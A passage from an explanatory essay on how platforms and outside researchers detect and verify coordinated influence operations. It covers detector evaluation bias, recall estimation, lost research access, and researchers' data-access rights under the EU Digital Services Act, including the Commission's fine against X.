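Di Marco and colleagues offer a way to prioritise clusters for review. They simulated how far a message would spread from an operation's accounts, and compared this with its spread from the same number of accounts chosen at random or from the centre of the retweet network. In the simulation, several state-backed operations spread the message at least as widely as the central accounts, while the coordinated accounts in the UK election data had little influence. Every connection has the same chance of passing the message on,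 so the simulation measures how well placed the accounts were, not how persuasive. That may still be enough to decide which of two clusters to review first.

An appeal can correct mistakes if the reviewer examines the evidence against the individual account. A reviewer who only confirms that the account was in the cluster repeats the original error. Platforms struggle to decide how much to explain, because a full explanation would help a wrongly suspended user rebut the decision but would also help an operator learn which signal to avoid.

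After a removal, investigators have to decide whether similar accounts are replacements, were missed the first time or belong to somebody else. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) compared 7,340 accounts that Twitter removed in June 2020 and attributed to Turkey's governing party, the AKP, with 7,973 suspected accounts that researchers found live on Twitter. The suspected accounts' tweets run from January 2020 to January 2021, so at least some of the accounts were active before the takedown and can't be replacements created after it. Those accounts could be part of the operation that Twitter missed, or they could belong to genuine AKP supporters, and the dates can't show which.

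### Why published tests may flatter detectors

Most public datasets contain only operations that a platform caught, so they may miss accounts that hide better, as Iannucci and colleagues warn. Testing a detector on these data partly measures whether it agrees with the platform's own methods.

Suppose there are ten careless operations and ten careful ones. The platform catches eight of the careless ones and one of the careful ones, and publishes all nine. A new detector finds 90% of the accounts in a careless operation and 20% in a careful one. Its average recall is 82% on the published operations but 33% on the 11 that the platform missed, nine of which are careful. The second figure matters to somebody hoping to find new operations, but no researcher can calculate it from the published data.

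Better comparison accounts do not solve this. Seckin and colleagues improved on earlier datasets by including posts by ordinary users on unrelated topics, but Twitter had identified all 26 operations in their dataset. The archives are also getting old, and even the October 2022 release that DiResta describes predates ChatGPT.

Besides using synthetic campaigns, a platform can estimate its recall from operations that somebody found by a different route. Suppose a platform finds 60 accounts by their devices, and an AI company independently finds 40 accounts in the same operation by matching its model's output to public posts. If 20 accounts are on both lists, the platform found half of the AI company's accounts, so its recall is probably around 50% and the operation has about 60 ÷ 0.5 = 120 accounts. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. But if both companies tend to find the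 same careless accounts, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of the operation's size too low.

### Who can check a platform's claim

Outside researchers lack a platform's technical records, but they can follow an operation from one platform to another, which a single company usually cannot do. DiResta writes that the evidence her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory gathered sometimes supported a platform's description of a network and sometimes did not. The team investigated covert operations run by contractors linked to the Pentagon as well as operations by America's adversaries.

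Much of this outside scrutiny has since disappeared. DiResta's September 2026 article describes X's announcement about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts as the company's first public takedown in years. X posted some examples but, as Engadget noted, did not list the accounts, so outsiders could not examine the whole network as they had with Twitter's releases. Researchers have also lost tools for collecting public posts. X ended Twitter's free access programme, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which let researchers follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta now offers approved researchers its Content Library instead.

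The American government has also dismantled much of its capacity to counter foreign influence. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, the FBI set up its Foreign Influence Task Force in 2017 and Congress created the Foreign Malign Influence Center in 2019, both during Donald Trump's first term. FDD says the Center has since been dismantled and wants a permanent replacement modelled on it. DiResta adds that the State Department's Global Engagement Center lost its funding, and she blames political pressure for the closure of the Stanford Internet Observatory.

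The dispute is whether this work amounted to censorship. Sarah Rogers, the State Department's Under Secretary for Public Diplomacy, released documents that she said proved the Global Engagement Center's heavy involvement in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. DiResta replies that the Center sent 15 relevant tips to the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project started by the Observatory, and that 13 of them mentioned foreign state media. The researchers thought nine were worth raising with a platform, and platforms ignored some of what the project sent them. DiResta writes that the Center didn't ask for anyone to be censored in any of the tips.

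DiResta helped run the project, so she is defending her own work. If her figures are right, they are hard to reconcile with a large censorship scheme. But a tip from a government can pressure a company even if it contains no request. That is a good reason to publish such tips afterwards, but a much weaker reason to stop investigating foreign operations. The State Department also seems to see some value in the work. Five days after Rogers's leak, one of its contractors advertised for researchers to analyse foreign propaganda and map bot networks.

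### Researcher access under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach, and that the Commission added Reddit and ChatGPT to the list of very large services in August 2026.

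Article 40 of the Act provides two routes, which Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, describe:

- Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform. Researchers apply to the platform itself, which must grant access without undue delay. It has been in effect since 2023.
- Article 40(4) covers non-public data. Researchers apply through a national regulator and must meet further conditions. It came fully into effect in October 2025.

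Public data are enough for studying shared links, timing and wording, but they are little use for checking a takedown because removed accounts are no longer public. To verify that removed accounts had shared devices, an outsider would need the non-public route or the platform's voluntary help.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision under the Act that a company had failed to comply. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists X's paid blue checkmark and its advertising archive among the breaches. Marsh and Seiling report that researcher access accounted for €40 million of the fine. The Commission found that X had no defined process for assessing researchers' applications in the first five months and granted none. In May 2024 X accepted 4.7% of applications. X mentioned only three employees who assessed them, all part-time,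 and the access it granted was equivalent to a commercial package costing at least $5,000 a month.

X's interpretation of the law would have excluded much research on influence operations. Marsh and Seiling give the example of an American who wants to study operations aimed at elections in several countries, some in the EU. X would have objected that the researcher was not based in the EU, that the project was not exclusively about the EU, and that it concerned how bad actors used X rather than how X itself worked. The Commission rejected this interpretation. The Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly includes risks from how people use a service.

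The decision also clarified that other platforms may not turn researchers away for lacking an institutional affiliation or working outside the EU. Netzpolitik's German-language article *Digital Services Act* adds that the Commission regards more than two months as undue delay and that eligible researchers may scrape public data (collect it automatically) without the platform's prior approval.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. X promised free access in suitable volumes, faster vetting, and terms of service that do not forbid eligible researchers from scraping. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had judged the plan as a whole insufficient. *X's Data Access Remedies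 Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) cites a tracker of applications to X in which no researcher had received direct access. Researchers choose to report to the tracker, so it may over-represent refusals, but X's record is still poor for a duty that had been in force for almost three years.

In February 2026 a Berlin court also ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, access to public data before the Hungarian election. The court treated Article 40(12) as a right that researchers can enforce themselves, in the country where they are based (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). The organisation had lost an earlier case over a German election because it waited too long to sue. Peers notes that the EU's courts have not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the Act, so other courts may not follow the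 Berlin ruling.

### The case for withholding data

The need to hide detection signals from operators justifies withholding device identifiers and detection thresholds, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the posts, which the operators already have.

Privacy is a more serious objection to releasing posts. If a platform publishes 10,000 accounts and is right about 95% of them, it has labelled 500 innocent people as part of an influence operation. An archive can also name private individuals the accounts replied to. Log-in records are even more dangerous because they could reveal where a dissident lives, and a government might obtain them through a friendly researcher or by hacking a university.

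Twitter tried to limit these risks in its archives. *Information Operations in Turkey* explains that, in the public files, Twitter used codes in place of the usernames and display names of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, and that researchers could apply for the originals. This protected small accounts from casual searches, but the files still contained their tweets, so anyone with an older copy of a distinctive tweet could find out who had posted it.

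X also cited data protection when it rejected researchers outside the EU. The Commission replied that X was responsible for making any data transfer comply with EU privacy law, so privacy affects how a platform shares data but does not excuse a blanket refusal. For the most sensitive records, a platform could let a few vetted researchers inspect a random sample on its premises and publish only their conclusions, such as how many of the sampled accounts shared a device with another member of the network. The public would have to trust the researchers, but would no longer have to rely on the company alone.
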